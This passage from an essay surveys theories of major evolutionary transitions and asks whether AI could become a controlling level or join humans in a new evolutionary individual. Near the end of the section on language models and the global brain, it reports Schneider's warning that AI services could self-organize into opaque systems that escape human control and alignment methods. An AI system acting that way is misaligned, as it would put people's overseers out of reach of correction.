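They go on to argue that an animal that perceives its surroundings can watch another animal and learn from what happens to it, without physical contact or transfer of material. If the young learn this way from the old, generation after generation, behaviour becomes a form of inheritance. Social groups and language, both on Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list, depend on it.

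The table that closes their paper shows where the case is weak. In it, the nervous system adds no new type of hereditary information and doesn't change transmission between generations. It qualifies through a new type of storage and a new kind of functioning whole. A critic could say that the real transition was social learning, which came later, and that the nervous system only made it possible, just as oxygen in the air made large animals possible without being a system of inheritance.

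But the genetic code has the same scores in that table. Jablonka and Lamb separate the origin of DNA from the origin of the code, and find that the code by itself added no new hereditary material and did not change how genes reach the next generation. Anyone who counts the code as a transition but not the nervous system therefore needs another reason. One possible reason is that every cell inherits the working code from its parent, whereas the circuits an animal builds by learning die with it. This seems a real difference, but it does not follow from the phrase "a change in how information is stored and transmitted".

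In 2023 Barron, Halina and Klein, a biologist and two philosophers, proposed in *Transitions in cognitive evolution* that a transition should change the range of forms that can evolve. They apply this to what they call the computational architecture of nervous systems, roughly how the parts are connected and what information reaches which part. According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation, their scheme has five types of cognitive system, sorted by how information flows within them. A jellyfish coordinates its body very differently from a worm, and on this account the difference is one of kind, not just in the number of nerve cells.

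This criterion involves both control and information, because a change in wiring alters both what an animal's brain can represent and which signals determine its next action. *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition* (Voudouris, Barron and colleagues, 2025) uses artificial neural networks as simplified models of information flow to examine whether such changes can produce a jump in ability. Sharp differences in what networks of the same size can learn when only the wiring differs would support the theory, while smooth improvement with size, whatever the wiring, would count against it. A result in artificial networks would not show whether the same changes in wiring took place in animals or had the same effect there.

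*Five steps to a world of intelligent life*, Science in Public's announcement of the 2023 paper, said that AI had a long way to go before it could join the list. That judgment concerned the machines of the time, and anyone applying the criterion now would have to look at how current systems are built.

Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, suggests keeping two lists, one of transitions in individuality and the other of cognitive transitions, which would have their own criteria. Both kinds of event widen what evolution can produce, but Saberi thinks it is confusing to make one a subset of the other. The proposal removes the contradiction over the nervous system by placing it on the second list. It also means that there is no single "next transition", so anyone who predicts that AI will be the next one has to say on which list.

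Researchers also disagree about the second list. Barron and colleagues explain each step by its immediate benefit to an animal with limited energy for its brain. Simona Ginsburg and Jablonka define the steps by types of learning and put more weight on how flexibly an animal develops. Saberi regards the two accounts as complementary because their lists roughly match.

### The state

A state applies the same laws to people who do not know one another and employs officials to enforce them, which is clearly control by Turchin's definition. Last finds three metasystem transitions in human history, each with a higher level of control than the one before. In his account, people achieved each transition by controlling a new source of energy and stabilized it with a more powerful medium for processing information.

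Under the information test, the candidate is writing rather than the state, even if Last is right that control and information arrived together. States used writing, but so did merchants and temples. A kingdom that borrowed its neighbour's script gained a means of government without adding a new form of transmission to the world.

The state fails the individuality test because its citizens still have children of their own, who can emigrate or live under a conqueror. States sometimes found colonies with similar laws, which is a loose kind of reproduction, but a citizen's line of descent does not depend on whether the state founds any.

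Counting the transitions is also difficult. The British author Max Pettersson included nation states among his nine levels of organization. He required that a higher level consist mainly of units from the level below, and that some of those units still exist independently. Heylighen objected in his 2000 review, *Evolutionary Transitions*, that households, neighbourhoods, cities, counties and regions would all meet both criteria. Turchin's test has the same problem, though Heylighen does not press the point. A mayor controls a city and a governor controls mayors, so a state could count as one transition or six.

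Still, the control test detects a change here that the other two miss. A farmer who comes under a tax collector, a magistrate and a recruiting officer has lost a good deal of behavioural autonomy, even if he raises as many children as before. Looking only at who reproduces is therefore a poor way to study how people's freedom of action changes.

### What Heylighen concedes to each side

Heylighen's review is the most direct comparison of the two traditions. He had worked with Turchin for years, which makes his concessions to the biologists somewhat more credible. He says that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry understood how organisms work much better than Turchin did, and that they held their explanations to a stricter standard by requiring every small step to be advantageous. Turchin's knowledge of biological mechanisms was limited, and his 1977 book skipped the question of how cooperation could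 evolve among units that gain by cheating.

Heylighen complains that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry have no general solution to that problem either. They treat each transition separately and often have to guess how a safeguard arose. For example, a fertilized egg destroys the few mitochondria that came in with the sperm. This prevents competition between two strains, in which the faster-multiplying strain might take over even if it harmed the cell. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry explain why such a safeguard is useful but not how it evolved. Heylighen also thinks their attention to particular cases makes it easy to lose sight of the wider picture, which Turchin described with a single unifying concept.

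He finds the beginnings of a link in John Stewart's *Evolution's Arrow* (2000). Stewart's answer to cheating is a "manager", a controller that takes over a group for selfish reasons and ends up making it more productive. A farmer weeds and spaces his crops because he wants to eat them, but the crops also grow and reproduce better than they would if competing with weeds and one another. Similarly, a chief who seizes power by force may later settle disputes because a quarrelling band is worth less to him.

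This would make control a cause of new individuals, so the first and third tests would often agree. But the farm is an odd example of this. Farmer and wheat both do well without becoming one individual, because each still has its own offspring and selection acts on each separately. Management can therefore make cooperation beneficial without merging the participants. Some groups also hold together without a manager in this concrete sense. Heylighen extends the term to "internal" managers, such as the genes that make an ant work for its nest, or a person's moral scruples. The term then covers nearly anything that keeps a group in order, and Stewart's idea is no longer more specific than Turchin's.

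### Is there one kind of event here?

Daniel McShea and Carl Simpson criticized the list of major transitions itself, arguing in 2011 that it is a miscellany. According to Okasha, they worry that the notion of a major transition has grown so broad that it sometimes seems to include any event an author thinks important, by whatever standard.

Of the two criteria that the 1995 book combined, the information criterion is more open to criticism. Saberi points out that "information" means one thing for DNA and another for language, and that different evolutionary pressures produced each. People who use the criterion also disagree about how to apply it. Szathmáry says multicellular bodies have a new system of inheritance, because their cells pass on which genes are active. Jablonka and Lamb have written about that kind of inheritance for decades, but they say multicellularity did not change transmission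 between generations, and they note that single-celled organisms already had the mechanism.

Szathmáry makes a serious reply, that new individuals often need new inheritance. The programme for the Konrad Lorenz Institute's 2007 workshop, *The Major Transitions Revisited*, described the 1995 theory as the coupling of two processes, richer heredity and new levels of individuality. Szathmáry calls the dual approach "a feature rather than a bug", and in his revised table every transition has an entry under both headings. Some of the entries are stretched. For language, the entry under individuality is large-scale cooperation among people who are not relatives, which, as Szathmáry accepts, is not a new individual.

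According to Saberi, Maureen O'Malley and Russell Powell would respond to the same confusion by giving up the search for a uniform category and speaking instead of "turning points", which may matter for different ecological and evolutionary reasons. Photosynthesis is an obvious candidate. In *Major Evolutionary Transitions and the Roles of Facilitation and Information*, Robin, Denton and colleagues (2021) note that it is missing from the standard lists because it created neither a new individual nor a new form of information. The eukaryotic cell is on every list, although eukaryotes remained a minor part of a world dominated by bacteria for roughly a billion years.

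Selection bias is a large part of the worry. People compile these lists by looking back along the line that leads to animals and to themselves, and a series chosen this way will look like progress even if evolution has no such tendency. The great majority of bacterial lineages never went through a transition. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995), in *The major evolutionary transitions*, denied that there is any theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex. Heylighen (1996), in *The Growth of Structural and Functional Complexity during Evolution*, openly defended a general trend and called such denials "lip service", since the same biologists went on to describe one increase after another.

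Okasha doubts that the available evidence could settle whether evolution tends towards larger units. Multicellular life may have evolved sixteen times or more, which suggests such a tendency. But aimless change would also have produced some increase, as in Szathmáry's null hypothesis. And if the increase stalls, a believer in the tendency can say that something held it back.

Okasha is firmer on definitions. He wants to use the individuality criterion alone, with Queller's unions of relatives and unions of strangers as two sub-kinds. He thinks this gives a general theory its best chance, but he does not promise that the theory will be worth having. Short-term advantage, the danger of cheating and selection between groups probably matter in every case, but these principles are so general that they may leave out what biologists most want to know, such as what the first cells' compartments were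 made of and how they formed. He thinks the wish for a common theory has already done some harm. Some microbiologists have called any substance that a bacterium secretes a "public good" without checking that making it lowers the bacterium's fitness or that it benefits other cells.

His argument is persuasive for a theory of how cooperation creates new organisms, but it gives less reason to stop calling language a major transition in a study of how knowledge accumulates.

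### Facts, purposes and the bar for AI

Part of the dispute is factual. Szathmáry's claim that new individuals need new inheritance can be checked against the many separate origins of multicellular life. If complex bodies appeared only in lineages that could reliably pass on which genes were active, the two criteria are closely connected in practice. If Stewart is right, the controller should appear before the parts stop reproducing separately. The experiments with neural networks provide evidence on whether a change in wiring can produce an abrupt gain in ability.

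Which events count as "major transitions" depends on what a person wants to explain, so none of these findings would settle it. The individuality test suits questions about conflict and cooperation, and the information test suits questions about what later evolution could build on. The control test is the most useful of the three for questions about what the parts are free to do. Much of the disagreement over sex, learning and the state arises because people ask different questions about events whose basic facts are not in doubt.

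The choice of test matters a great deal for AI because the two tests set very different bars, and the bar for the control test is very low. Principia Cybernetica counts a Fortran compiler, so computers had passed this test before 1960. An AI system that assigns parts of a job to other AI systems and checks their work also passes, even if it directs only one of them. By this test, AI has brought about a metasystem transition, but we can infer very little from that about how much has changed.

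The individuality test is far more demanding, and AI systems would not meet any of its conditions just by giving and taking orders. They would first have to reproduce separately, with differences that their copies inherit. They would then have to lose the ability to reproduce except as parts of a group, and the group would have to produce offspring groups and have little internal conflict.

The threshold for the information test is the hardest to identify. Robin and colleagues list five levels of information: genes, chemical marks that alter how genes work, learning, signs left outside the body (from scent marks to books), and "dark information", which computer programs produce by steps too complicated for any organism to repeat. Their examples of dark information include search engines and climate models, so by their account this level already existed in 2021. They speculate that it could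 lead to a union of living and nonliving things. But they define the level by what produced the information, not how it travels. A climate model's forecast reaches people in files and printed reports, just as a forecast worked out by hand does.

A better case for AI comes from the weak point in the argument about nervous systems, which is that what an animal learns dies with its circuits unless another animal watches and learns it afresh. An artificial neural network stores what it learns as a long list of numbers, which an engineer can copy to another machine without teaching that machine anything. If heritable information includes what a system has learned during its existence, this copying is a new way of passing it on, even if no AI system ever directs another.

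## The cybernetic forecast: people joined into a larger mind

Turchin expected the next great transition to join human brains to one another, not to put a machine in charge of them. In the last chapter of his 1977 book, he wrote that people's nervous systems would undoubtedly exchange information directly one day, perhaps quite soon. In keeping with his definition of a transition, he assumed that a higher system of control would form over the combined network.

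### A controller above people, or a merged mind

Turchin considered two ways this might feel from within. In one, each person's consciousness would stay as it is, and the controller would be something alien above it that nobody could directly experience. In the other, individual minds would merge into a single "Supreme Soul". He thought a merger was more probable, and also more attractive because a combined mind could outlive any one of its members and so complete long plans.

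He didn't explain why a merger was more probable, and his own ladder of controls seems to suggest the opposite. When an animal begins to learn, its reflexes continue under the new control rather than merging into it. By analogy, individual thought would continue under a new level of control.

Turchin worried that people might not want to be joined, and that anyone who understood the brain in detail might be able to change what they wanted. Humanity could then settle into the kind of perfectly stable, contented society that Zamyatin and Huxley described in their novels, and stop developing. To prevent this, he thought no level of control should ever become final, but he did not know whether anything could guarantee that. He also wondered whether people, like ants, might be unsuitable material for a higher level. He advised keeping as many variations as possible alive, so that humanity could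 turn back from a wrong path.

### Super-beings and "human plankton"

In *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, dated October 1989 on Principia Cybernetica Web, Turchin and Joslyn predicted that social integration would continue in two dimensions. In "width", existing cultures would grow into a world society with a world government. In "depth", some people would join their nervous systems and become "human super-beings".

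They presented this as a route to immortality. They viewed a person as a form of organization that includes many levels of control and could survive a change in the material that carries it. They compared such persons to genes, which outlast the bodies they build but mutate along the way. The persons who evolve from us might therefore differ from us as much as we differ from viruses.

Turchin and Joslyn did not expect everyone to join. They thought a new level was unlikely to absorb everything below it, because most living matter still consists of single-celled and very simple organisms, long after animals evolved. Joining would also be voluntary and require sacrifices, and people differ in how strongly they want to live forever. Most people would remain what the manifesto calls "human plankton". The integrated minority would eventually control the universe, and the rest would be unable to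 compete with it.

The second half of this prediction does not follow from the first. Plankton flourish because they live in ways that animals do not, so they are poor evidence that the unintegrated must lose. Turchin and Joslyn based their argument on space travel instead. A voyage to a distant star might take ten to fifty generations, and they thought nobody would undertake it without living to enjoy the result. Yet they also wrote in the same manifesto that the wish to contribute to something that outlasts one's death probably lies behind all the major creative achievements of history. If so, mortal people might make the voyage anyway. The choice to join might also not be very free if refusing meant losing all influence over the future.

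Four years later, Heylighen, Joslyn and Turchin gave machines a larger role in the forecast. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Super- and/or Meta-being(s)*, they described hybrids in which the border between brain and computer no longer matters, and nervous systems connect to machines as well as to one another. They left open whether the result would be an individual (a "meta-being") or a society of beings (a "super-being"), and said the answer needed a careful analysis of how the different levels interact in selection.

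Under the individuality test from the biologists' debate, the hybrid would be closer to an individual if its members could multiply only when the whole did. If they could still copy themselves separately, it would be a society, however closely they communicated. The manifesto allows for persons who reproduce themselves "in different materials", which suggests a society.

The answer also affects the promise of immortality. A member would survive death only if the system preserved that person's own organization. Heylighen, Joslyn and Turchin argued for something much weaker, that the death of one biological component would no longer kill the system. An army already meets this weaker condition because it survives the death of a soldier, but that doesn't make the soldier immortal.

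### Where machines stood in Turchin's scheme

In 1977 Turchin gave machines the more modest role of taking over routine work. He held that a creative act is itself a metasystem transition, because it goes beyond the existing system and sets up a new level of control. Once people know the rules, repeating the act is routine, and a machine can in principle do it. People then move to whatever level is still creative, until that becomes routine too. For example, computers relieved astronomers of the thousands of sums they once did on paper to find the exact positions of the planets.

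Turchin saw the beginnings of the same change in physics, where machines scanned photographs for the tracks of particles. He expected machines to later devise experiments themselves, following general recommendations from a higher level of science. In his day, work became routine long before a machine could do it, but he expected this delay to disappear or shrink to a minimum.

He also wrongly thought that machines could not properly select and organize scientific information until people had completely formalized the language of science, meaning put it into exact symbols and rules. Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, can summarize scientific prose that nobody has formalized. Machines can therefore take over work whose rules nobody has written down, so the upward-moving boundary no longer shows which jobs are safe from them.

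A defender of Turchin could say that such work had always followed hidden rules, since Turchin counted the writing of stereotyped articles as uncreative. But if everything a machine does is then counted as routine, no observation could ever show a machine doing creative work.

In defining a metasystem transition, Principia Cybernetica also keeps people in charge. It says that the human user of an instrument such as a computer is always at the top of the hierarchy of control, and so need not be mentioned. This follows from treating computers as instruments. The definition requires only a "mechanism" that controls the parts, and a machine could be that mechanism. In a warehouse where a program assigns each worker's next task, the program controls the workers even though a manager decides to use it. Someone who forecasts that AI will become the controlling level can therefore use Turchin's definition,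 but Turchin did not make that forecast.

### Heylighen's global brain

In *The Global Brain as a Model of the Future Information Society*, an introduction to a journal issue, Heylighen (2017) describes the network that connects people and technology as a nervous system for a social superorganism, a collective organism made of individual ones. In this later work, the Internet has already begun to do what Turchin expected of direct links between brains, so the forecast does not depend on joining nervous systems.

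Heylighen, Beigi and Vidal (2024), in *The Third Story of the Universe*, apply the idea to all of humanity, together with its technology and the ecosystems it controls. They compare shipping routes, pipelines and power lines to blood vessels, and the Internet to nerves. No world government directs this system. Demand in one place draws in supply from another, which largely fits Heylighen's 1995 definition, where constraint replaced the separate controller. They concede that humanity is less well integrated than an ant colony and has far more internal conflict.

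Heylighen and colleagues cite the Covid pandemic as part of their evidence. Scientists isolated an unknown virus and sequenced its genome within months, and they developed vaccines in record time, helped by worldwide collaboration over the Internet. The pandemic killed millions of people and disrupted supply chains, but Heylighen's group points out that it did not lead to famine, economic collapse or a lasting recession. They see this as a sign of resilience and collective intelligence.

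The episode shows that people in many countries can solve a problem together quickly. It is weaker evidence that the whole world was acting as one organism, because governments closed their borders and rich countries bought most of the early vaccine doses. Heylighen and colleagues can credit the successes to the superorganism and attribute such conflicts to incomplete integration, which makes their view compatible with almost any outcome.

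A more testable claim is that closer connection makes humanity better at solving problems. Researchers could compare groups with more and fewer links among their members. If the better-connected groups regularly made worse decisions, that would be evidence against the claim. They might, because Heylighen and colleagues themselves report that oversimplified, emotional and false information spreads more easily than other information.

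The comparison with an organism also fails in one important respect, because natural selection cannot improve the global superorganism as a whole. Bodies and ant colonies became integrated through selection among many bodies and many colonies, but there is only one global superorganism, and it has no rivals or offspring. Heylighen and colleagues think that people can use their intelligence to seek cooperation deliberately, which would shorten the trial and error. This could work, but people would then be designing the system, and the history of bodies and colonies would give little assurance that they will succeed.

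### Last's fourth transition

Last's 2015 theory places the forecast in a historical pattern in which each larger human organization depended on a new energy source and a new information medium.

| Organization | Energy | Medium | People in one organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bands and tribes | Hunted and cooked meat | Spoken language | Typically 100–250 |
| Chiefdoms and kingdoms | Crops and domestic animals | Writing | From 1,000 to 100 million |
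| Nation-states | Fossil fuels | Printing press | Up to about 1.5 billion |
| A possible fourth level | Solar power | The Internet | 8–12 billion |

The pattern is less regular than it appears in the table. Last says that a new medium has always come before the new energy source became stable. But writing appeared thousands of years after the first farming, so the claim depends heavily on when farming counts as "stable". The Inca, whom he names as an example of a vast agricultural empire, kept their records on knotted cords and had no conventional script, though Last could accept the cords as equivalent to writing. East Asia had movable type by 1041, centuries before Gutenberg, but industrialization began in England. Last notes that printing had much larger effects in Europe. Such allowances make the pattern easier to fit to the past but less useful for prediction. He also counts nuclear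 fusion as "solar", because it imitates what happens in stars.

The fourth row also lacks a controller, which Turchin's definition requires. Last accepts that every metasystem transition depends on new controls, but he leaves open what they would be. He mentions a body like the United Nations, closer cooperation between states on the model of the European Union, and a new kind of control based on AI and collective intelligence. He also allows for fragmentation into stronger local government, which would hardly be a higher level.

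His clearest prediction is that new forms of organization will challenge nation-states this century and perhaps replace them. If the Internet and solar power matured while states kept or tightened their control over people, travel and communication, that would count against the prediction. A challenge alone would be weak evidence for it, because states have always faced challenges.

Last has also proposed what might replace the nation-state. According to organism.earth, a website that collects such works, he favours partly automated, partly collaborative networks that would manage shared resources outside both the state and the market. In *Global Brain*, which appeared two years before ChatGPT, Last (2020) describes a superintelligence that emerges from people and information technology together and is spread across the whole network rather than held in one machine.

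### Stewart's managers

John Stewart also uses his idea of the self-interested manager to explain why organizations should keep growing. He argues that because cooperation brings gains at any scale, evolution favours managed cooperation on ever larger scales, with a manager as the controller at each one.

Suppose the boats of a fishing village land only 100 tonnes a year because everyone catches fish too young. A chief who takes a tenth of the catch gets 10 tonnes. If he protects the young fish and the catch rises to 150 tonnes, he gets 15 and the villagers keep 135, so everybody gains. But he could take half, which would give him 75 tonnes and leave the villagers worse off than if they had no chief. He probably won't if they can move to another village, or if a better-run neighbour might conquer his.

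Similar competition among larger groups could also favour good managers, and the evidence is the long sequence from genes to cells, bodies and states. Citing Stewart, Last suggests that something may supersede the nation-state this century. The sequence is real, but people compiled it by looking back along the lines that did grow, and recent political history fits it less neatly. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, mostly because empires broke up. Stewart's supporters can reply that the new states then joined larger organizations.

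A long decline in the size of cooperating groups would count against the argument, as would large, stable groups without a manager. But Heylighen also counts "internal" managers, such as moral scruples, which makes groups without a manager almost impossible to find. The argument is weakest at its final step, a manager of the whole planet. Competition from better-run groups, and the risk that subjects will leave, might restrain a chief. A world manager would face neither, so earlier transitions cannot show that it would keep cooperation beneficial for the people it managed.

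### Language models and the global brain

Chatbots have since given the global brain components that can answer questions and carry out tasks. Heylighen discussed them in March 2026 in his newsletter, *The Self-Organizing Universe*. He denied that language models are sentient, said this matters for judging existential risk, and linked the question of whether chatbots can suffer to their lack of goal-directedness. According to another post that month, people's role in the age of AI is to grow information rather than consume it. In April he published *The Next Transition: Beyond Thinking*, on AI and the future of humanity.

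In the 2024 paper, goal-directedness is a basic property of life. Even a bacterium has it, because it moves towards food and away from poison. If language models lack it, they would seem to be channels and processors in the global brain, with people still supplying the goals. But Turchin and his colleagues used a looser standard for having a goal, which even a thermostat meets, though it has no feelings. An AI system could therefore control people in Turchin's sense even if Heylighen is right that it is not sentient.

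In lectures at the University of Lisbon in June 2024, the philosopher Susan Schneider described a global brain that might escape human control without any single AI system taking over. She argued that many people are becoming nodes in such a network. She also warned that AI services from different companies might organize themselves into opaque "megasystems", and that the usual methods of making an AI system act as people intend would not cover these. Control would then come from the services' interactions, which no company had designed. This would be much less worrying if testing each service on its own could predict how the services behaved together.

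## The claim that humans and AI could become one evolutionary individual

A global brain could direct what people do without changing who leaves descendants. Since 2023, the biologist Paul Rainey, who worked on the bacterial mat experiments, has asked whether people and AI could come to reproduce together, so that natural selection would act on the combination. This question is the individuality test, which is the hardest test for AI to pass.

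### A device that parents pass on

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, first considered whether people could merge with one another, like bees in a hive, and thought it almost impossible. One society may replace another, but societies do not leave offspring societies that resemble them, so he compared this to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain. A government could try to force a merger by assigning people to groups, forbidding them to move or have children outside their group, and splitting each successful group in two. But individuals would gain by breaking such burdensome rules, so the groups would depend on constant outside enforcement.

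He saw far more potential in a union with machines. People already vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. Their devices do not reproduce, but people can copy what is on them. If a law required everyone to have an AI device, and parents to copy its contents to a new device for each child, the child would inherit the parents' genes along with algorithms that the parents' use had shaped. Selection would then act on combinations of person and device if some led to more children than others, even though the device never entered an egg or sperm. The law would be a scaffold, like the reeds that keep bacterial mats apart in a pond.

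Rainey illustrates such a scaffold with an experiment on two strains of bacteria that differ only in whether their fluorescent protein is red or green. His colleagues grew mixtures of the two in 60 separate wells. Every 48 hours they kept 30 of the mixtures and used two samples of about 100 cells from each to start the next 60. When they chose the 30 at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 cycles. When they chose the mixtures closest to half and half, both strains persisted.

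An outside rule can therefore hold two partners together even if one grows faster. Rainey expects the strains eventually to evolve interactions that keep the mixture balanced without the rule, and mathematical models support this, but the experiment did not reach that stage. Thirty-five human generations of 30 years each would take 1,050 years. Rainey calls a human–AI transition "imminently realizable", but this can apply only to setting up the rule of inheritance, because natural selection would need centuries to adapt the partners to each other.

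He also answers the objection that AI is not special because people and hammers have shaped each other too. He replies that an AI system learns from its user and responds at once, so the two could quickly become dependent on each other. This explains why dependence might grow faster with AI, but learning within one lifetime is not heredity. If every child were required to inherit a copy of the family hammer, the resulting pairs of people and hammers would also resemble their parents.

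### The 2025 essay and a single global system

In September 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg published an essay in the journal PNAS about a different kind of AI. They imagine a system that spreads throughout the world's societies, advises people, learns from them and persists without replicating (opening paragraphs, reproduced on Bownds's blog in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, 2025). According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they see early signs of this in AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers, and in their growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. In a future union, people would provide reproduction and energy while AI coordinated information, roughly as the parts of a complex cell divide their work.

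Rainey and Hochberg acknowledge a limit to the cell comparison (C C, 2025, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, discussion forum post). The complex cell began with two lineages that already reproduced separately, whereas people made AI, as they made agriculture and language.

Another difficulty is that if everyone is coupled to the same AI, the combinations differ only in their human part, so selection has no differences between AI systems to act on. Bownds summarizes the essay as suggesting that cultures with different AI systems could compete, which would restore the variation. But Rainey's own point about the squirrels applies here, because a culture that displaces its neighbour has not produced offspring.

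### Three routes, and which ones pass

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* sets a clearer standard. "Autogenic" means that the new component arises within a lineage. Human–AI composites can become individuals only if the composites themselves form a Darwinian population, with parents and offspring. Rainey considers three ways AI might become involved.

| Kind of AI | How it continues | Would human–AI composites reproduce? |
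|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | Developers retrain and update it | No, only the people would |
| Reproducing AI | It has its own line of descendants | Yes, if people and AI came to reproduce in step |
| Inherited AI | Parents pass a version to each child | Yes, if the child's version resembled the parents' |

Persistent AI includes today's language models. Developers carry improvements from one version to the next, which Rainey compares to Lamarckian inheritance, the passing on of traits acquired during life. Such a system can change which people have more children, for example by influencing how they choose partners, but this does not give the human-AI composite any offspring. Rainey describes a borderline case in which institutions allow people to reproduce only in conjunction with a particular AI system, but he places this case largely outside full individuality. The persistent system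 in the PNAS essay would therefore not be enough by itself to make humans and AI one evolutionary individual.

If AI could reproduce and had its own line of descent, it could form a union of strangers with humans, in Queller's sense, with the usual risk that the partners' interests would diverge. The union would pass the test only if the human and AI lines became reliably coupled. Whether AI can reproduce is a separate empirical question.

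Rainey considers an inherited AI device the clearest candidate, because with a stable rule of transmission, the combination of person and device would have parents and offspring from the start. It passes his test more easily than the one used by West and colleagues, who also require that the parts can no longer reproduce alone. A person who threw the device away could still have children. Rainey accepts that the dependence would be one-sided at first, with only the device depending on the person.

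Language is a difficult case for this argument. In the October 2025 preprint of *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey denies that people and their languages form a new individual, although he says that every child acquires a language and that human society is unthinkable without it. One of his reasons is that a language has no evolutionary interests apart from those of its speakers. But an assistant that spreads only when parents copy it has no separate interests either. Rainey also says that reliable transmission from parent to offspring is enough for the composite to have heritable differences in fitness. By that standard, a person and a mother tongue should qualify too. He could answer that AI may become semi-autonomous in a way that language cannot, but that autonomy would make it more like the reproducing AI of the second route.

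His claims have become more cautious. In 2023 he called a transition between people and AI devices likely. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) says that the latest paper does not predict such a transition but only clarifies how people could recognize one. The institute also announced a workshop on the topic for November 2026 in Plön, Germany, so no results are available as of early October.

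### How long would a family's AI stay distinctive?

Inheritance by copying works only if the child's assistant still resembles the parents' assistant when the child becomes a parent. The following calculation is original to this report and uses invented figures.

Suppose a researcher scores assistants on how cautious their health advice is. One family's assistant scores 10 points above average, and the family's newborn receives an exact copy. If the copy doesn't change, the child can pass on the same 10-point difference 30 years later. But suppose the provider replaces the underlying model every six months, and each replacement preserves 90 percent of the remaining difference. The difference falls to 9 points, then 8.1, and after 30 years and 60 replacements, it is about 0.02 points.

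| Share of the difference kept at each replacement | Points left after 30 years, new model every six months | Points left after 30 years, new model every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Practically 0 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 5.5 | 9.0 |

The effect of selection shrinks in the same proportion. Suppose people with cautious assistants have more children, so that the average newborn's assistant scores one point higher for caution than it otherwise would. If a new model arrived every six months and each kept 90 percent of the remaining gain, only about 0.002 points would be left when those children became parents.

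Rainey also asks whether a child should inherit an assistant from one parent or both, and suspects that one would work better, as with mitochondria. Arithmetic supports this. If a child's assistant were the average of two unrelated parental assistants, the variance in scores among families would halve each generation, leaving about 3 percent of the original variance after five generations.

A defender could reply that a provider might carry a family's complete conversation history into every new model. Retention could then be close to 99 percent, though only the history would be inherited, not the model. Children may also train their assistants to behave much like their parents' assistants. But if they do so because of their genes and upbringing, the resemblance would exist even if every child started with a blank assistant.

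Rainey worried that states or religious groups would interfere with what parents pass on. A provider would also interfere just by updating its product. The new model reaches millions of unrelated users at once, and its spread depends on sales, which may have little to do with how many children those users have. In this respect the model resembles bacteria that can spread between unrelated hosts.

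### Contagious tumours

Rainey also needs to show that something produced inside a lineage can become a separate Darwinian population, or part of a new individual. His best example of a separate population is transmissible cancer. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and several kinds of shellfish, tumour cells pass from one animal to another. The cells outlive the animal in which the tumour began, accumulate mutations and undergo natural selection. The dog cancer began as part of one animal's body and has become a long-lived lineage of parasites.

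These tumours separated from the body and harmed it, so they are examples of escape rather than union. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* uses the bacterial mats as its example of union, because cheats that arose inside a mat came to serve as its germ line. The two examples show that a lineage can produce its own future partner or parasite. They are less useful for understanding AI, because tumour cells and bacteria could already divide.

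The preprint includes a closer match to a manufactured component, the peroxisome, which is a small compartment that complex cells build from their own proteins. Peroxisomes contain no DNA, but cells pass them on when dividing and have come to depend on them. Yet Rainey says that peroxisomes, unlike the partners in an ordinary symbiosis, have no distinct evolutionary interests. He therefore has precedents for different parts of the process, but none for a manufactured object that became a partner in a new individual.

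### Companies that have offspring

The 2026 paper's example of companies does not depend on the slow pace of human generations. Companies vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce. A courier firm, however, could let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, control its routes, prices, staff training and hiring rules. The owners could then copy the agents to another city and hire local drivers, and the new firm would closely resemble the old one. Firms that produced more such copies would become more common. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* suggests that these firms would tend to select, train and keep people who complied with the AI's routines.

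Schönfeldt develops the idea further in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, a short theoretical abstract. It argues that organizations rarely replicate today because training people and transferring a structure takes so many resources, and that with AI agents replication could soon take few. Fast-food chains already copy detailed routines to new branches without AI, so AI would change only the resources needed and the accuracy of the copies, though that could still matter a great deal.

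Firms can also have much shorter generations than humans. If a firm founds a new firm every two years, 15 generations of firms pass in one human generation. With the invented figures from the family example, a firm's AI would go through four model replacements before the firm reproduced and would keep 6.6 of its 10 distinctive points, compared with 0.02 for the family.

But the people in these firms would not be part of the lineage in the way the AI was. The new firm hires strangers, much as a young legume takes up root bacteria from the soil. Its employees have children independently of the firm, and those children need not work for it or its descendants. Selection could therefore shape the firms' routines, and hiring could favour compliant workers, without the workers losing any reproductive autonomy, though they might lose much of their behavioural autonomy during working hours. Schönfeldt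 argues that membership could bring people fitness advantages they would not have outside. This would strengthen the case if it affected how many children they had, which higher pay alone would not show.

### A simulated user and chatbot

Other researchers define an individual without reference to reproduction. In *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025) use David Krakauer and colleagues' definition, in which an individual is a system that carries information from its past into its future. They ask whether a person and a chatbot could form one such system.

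Their model is a game with three players: a user, a machine and the user's environment. The user can learn from the environment, which takes effort, or ask the machine, which is easier but less reliable. They suggest that a person who asks the machine more often could get worse at finding things out independently, and so come to ask the machine even more.

In the simulation, each player is in one of two states. The user has good or poor knowledge of a task, the machine has a stronger or weaker model, and the environment is complex or simple. Each player's next state is random, with probabilities that depend on the current states and on weights that the researchers set. A high weight for the machine, for example, means that it strongly affects the user's next state. The simulated user learns by trial and error which kind of prompt brings the larger reward. Hu-Bolz and Stovold averaged their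 results over 50 runs.

They used three measures from information theory. Entropy measures how unpredictable the states are. Mutual information measures how much knowing one player's state reduces uncertainty about another's. If user and machine each spend half the time in each of two states, their mutual information is zero when the states are independent, about 0.53 bits when they match nine times in ten, and one bit when they always match. Transfer entropy adds direction. It measures how much one player's past improves a prediction of the other's next state that already uses the other's own past.

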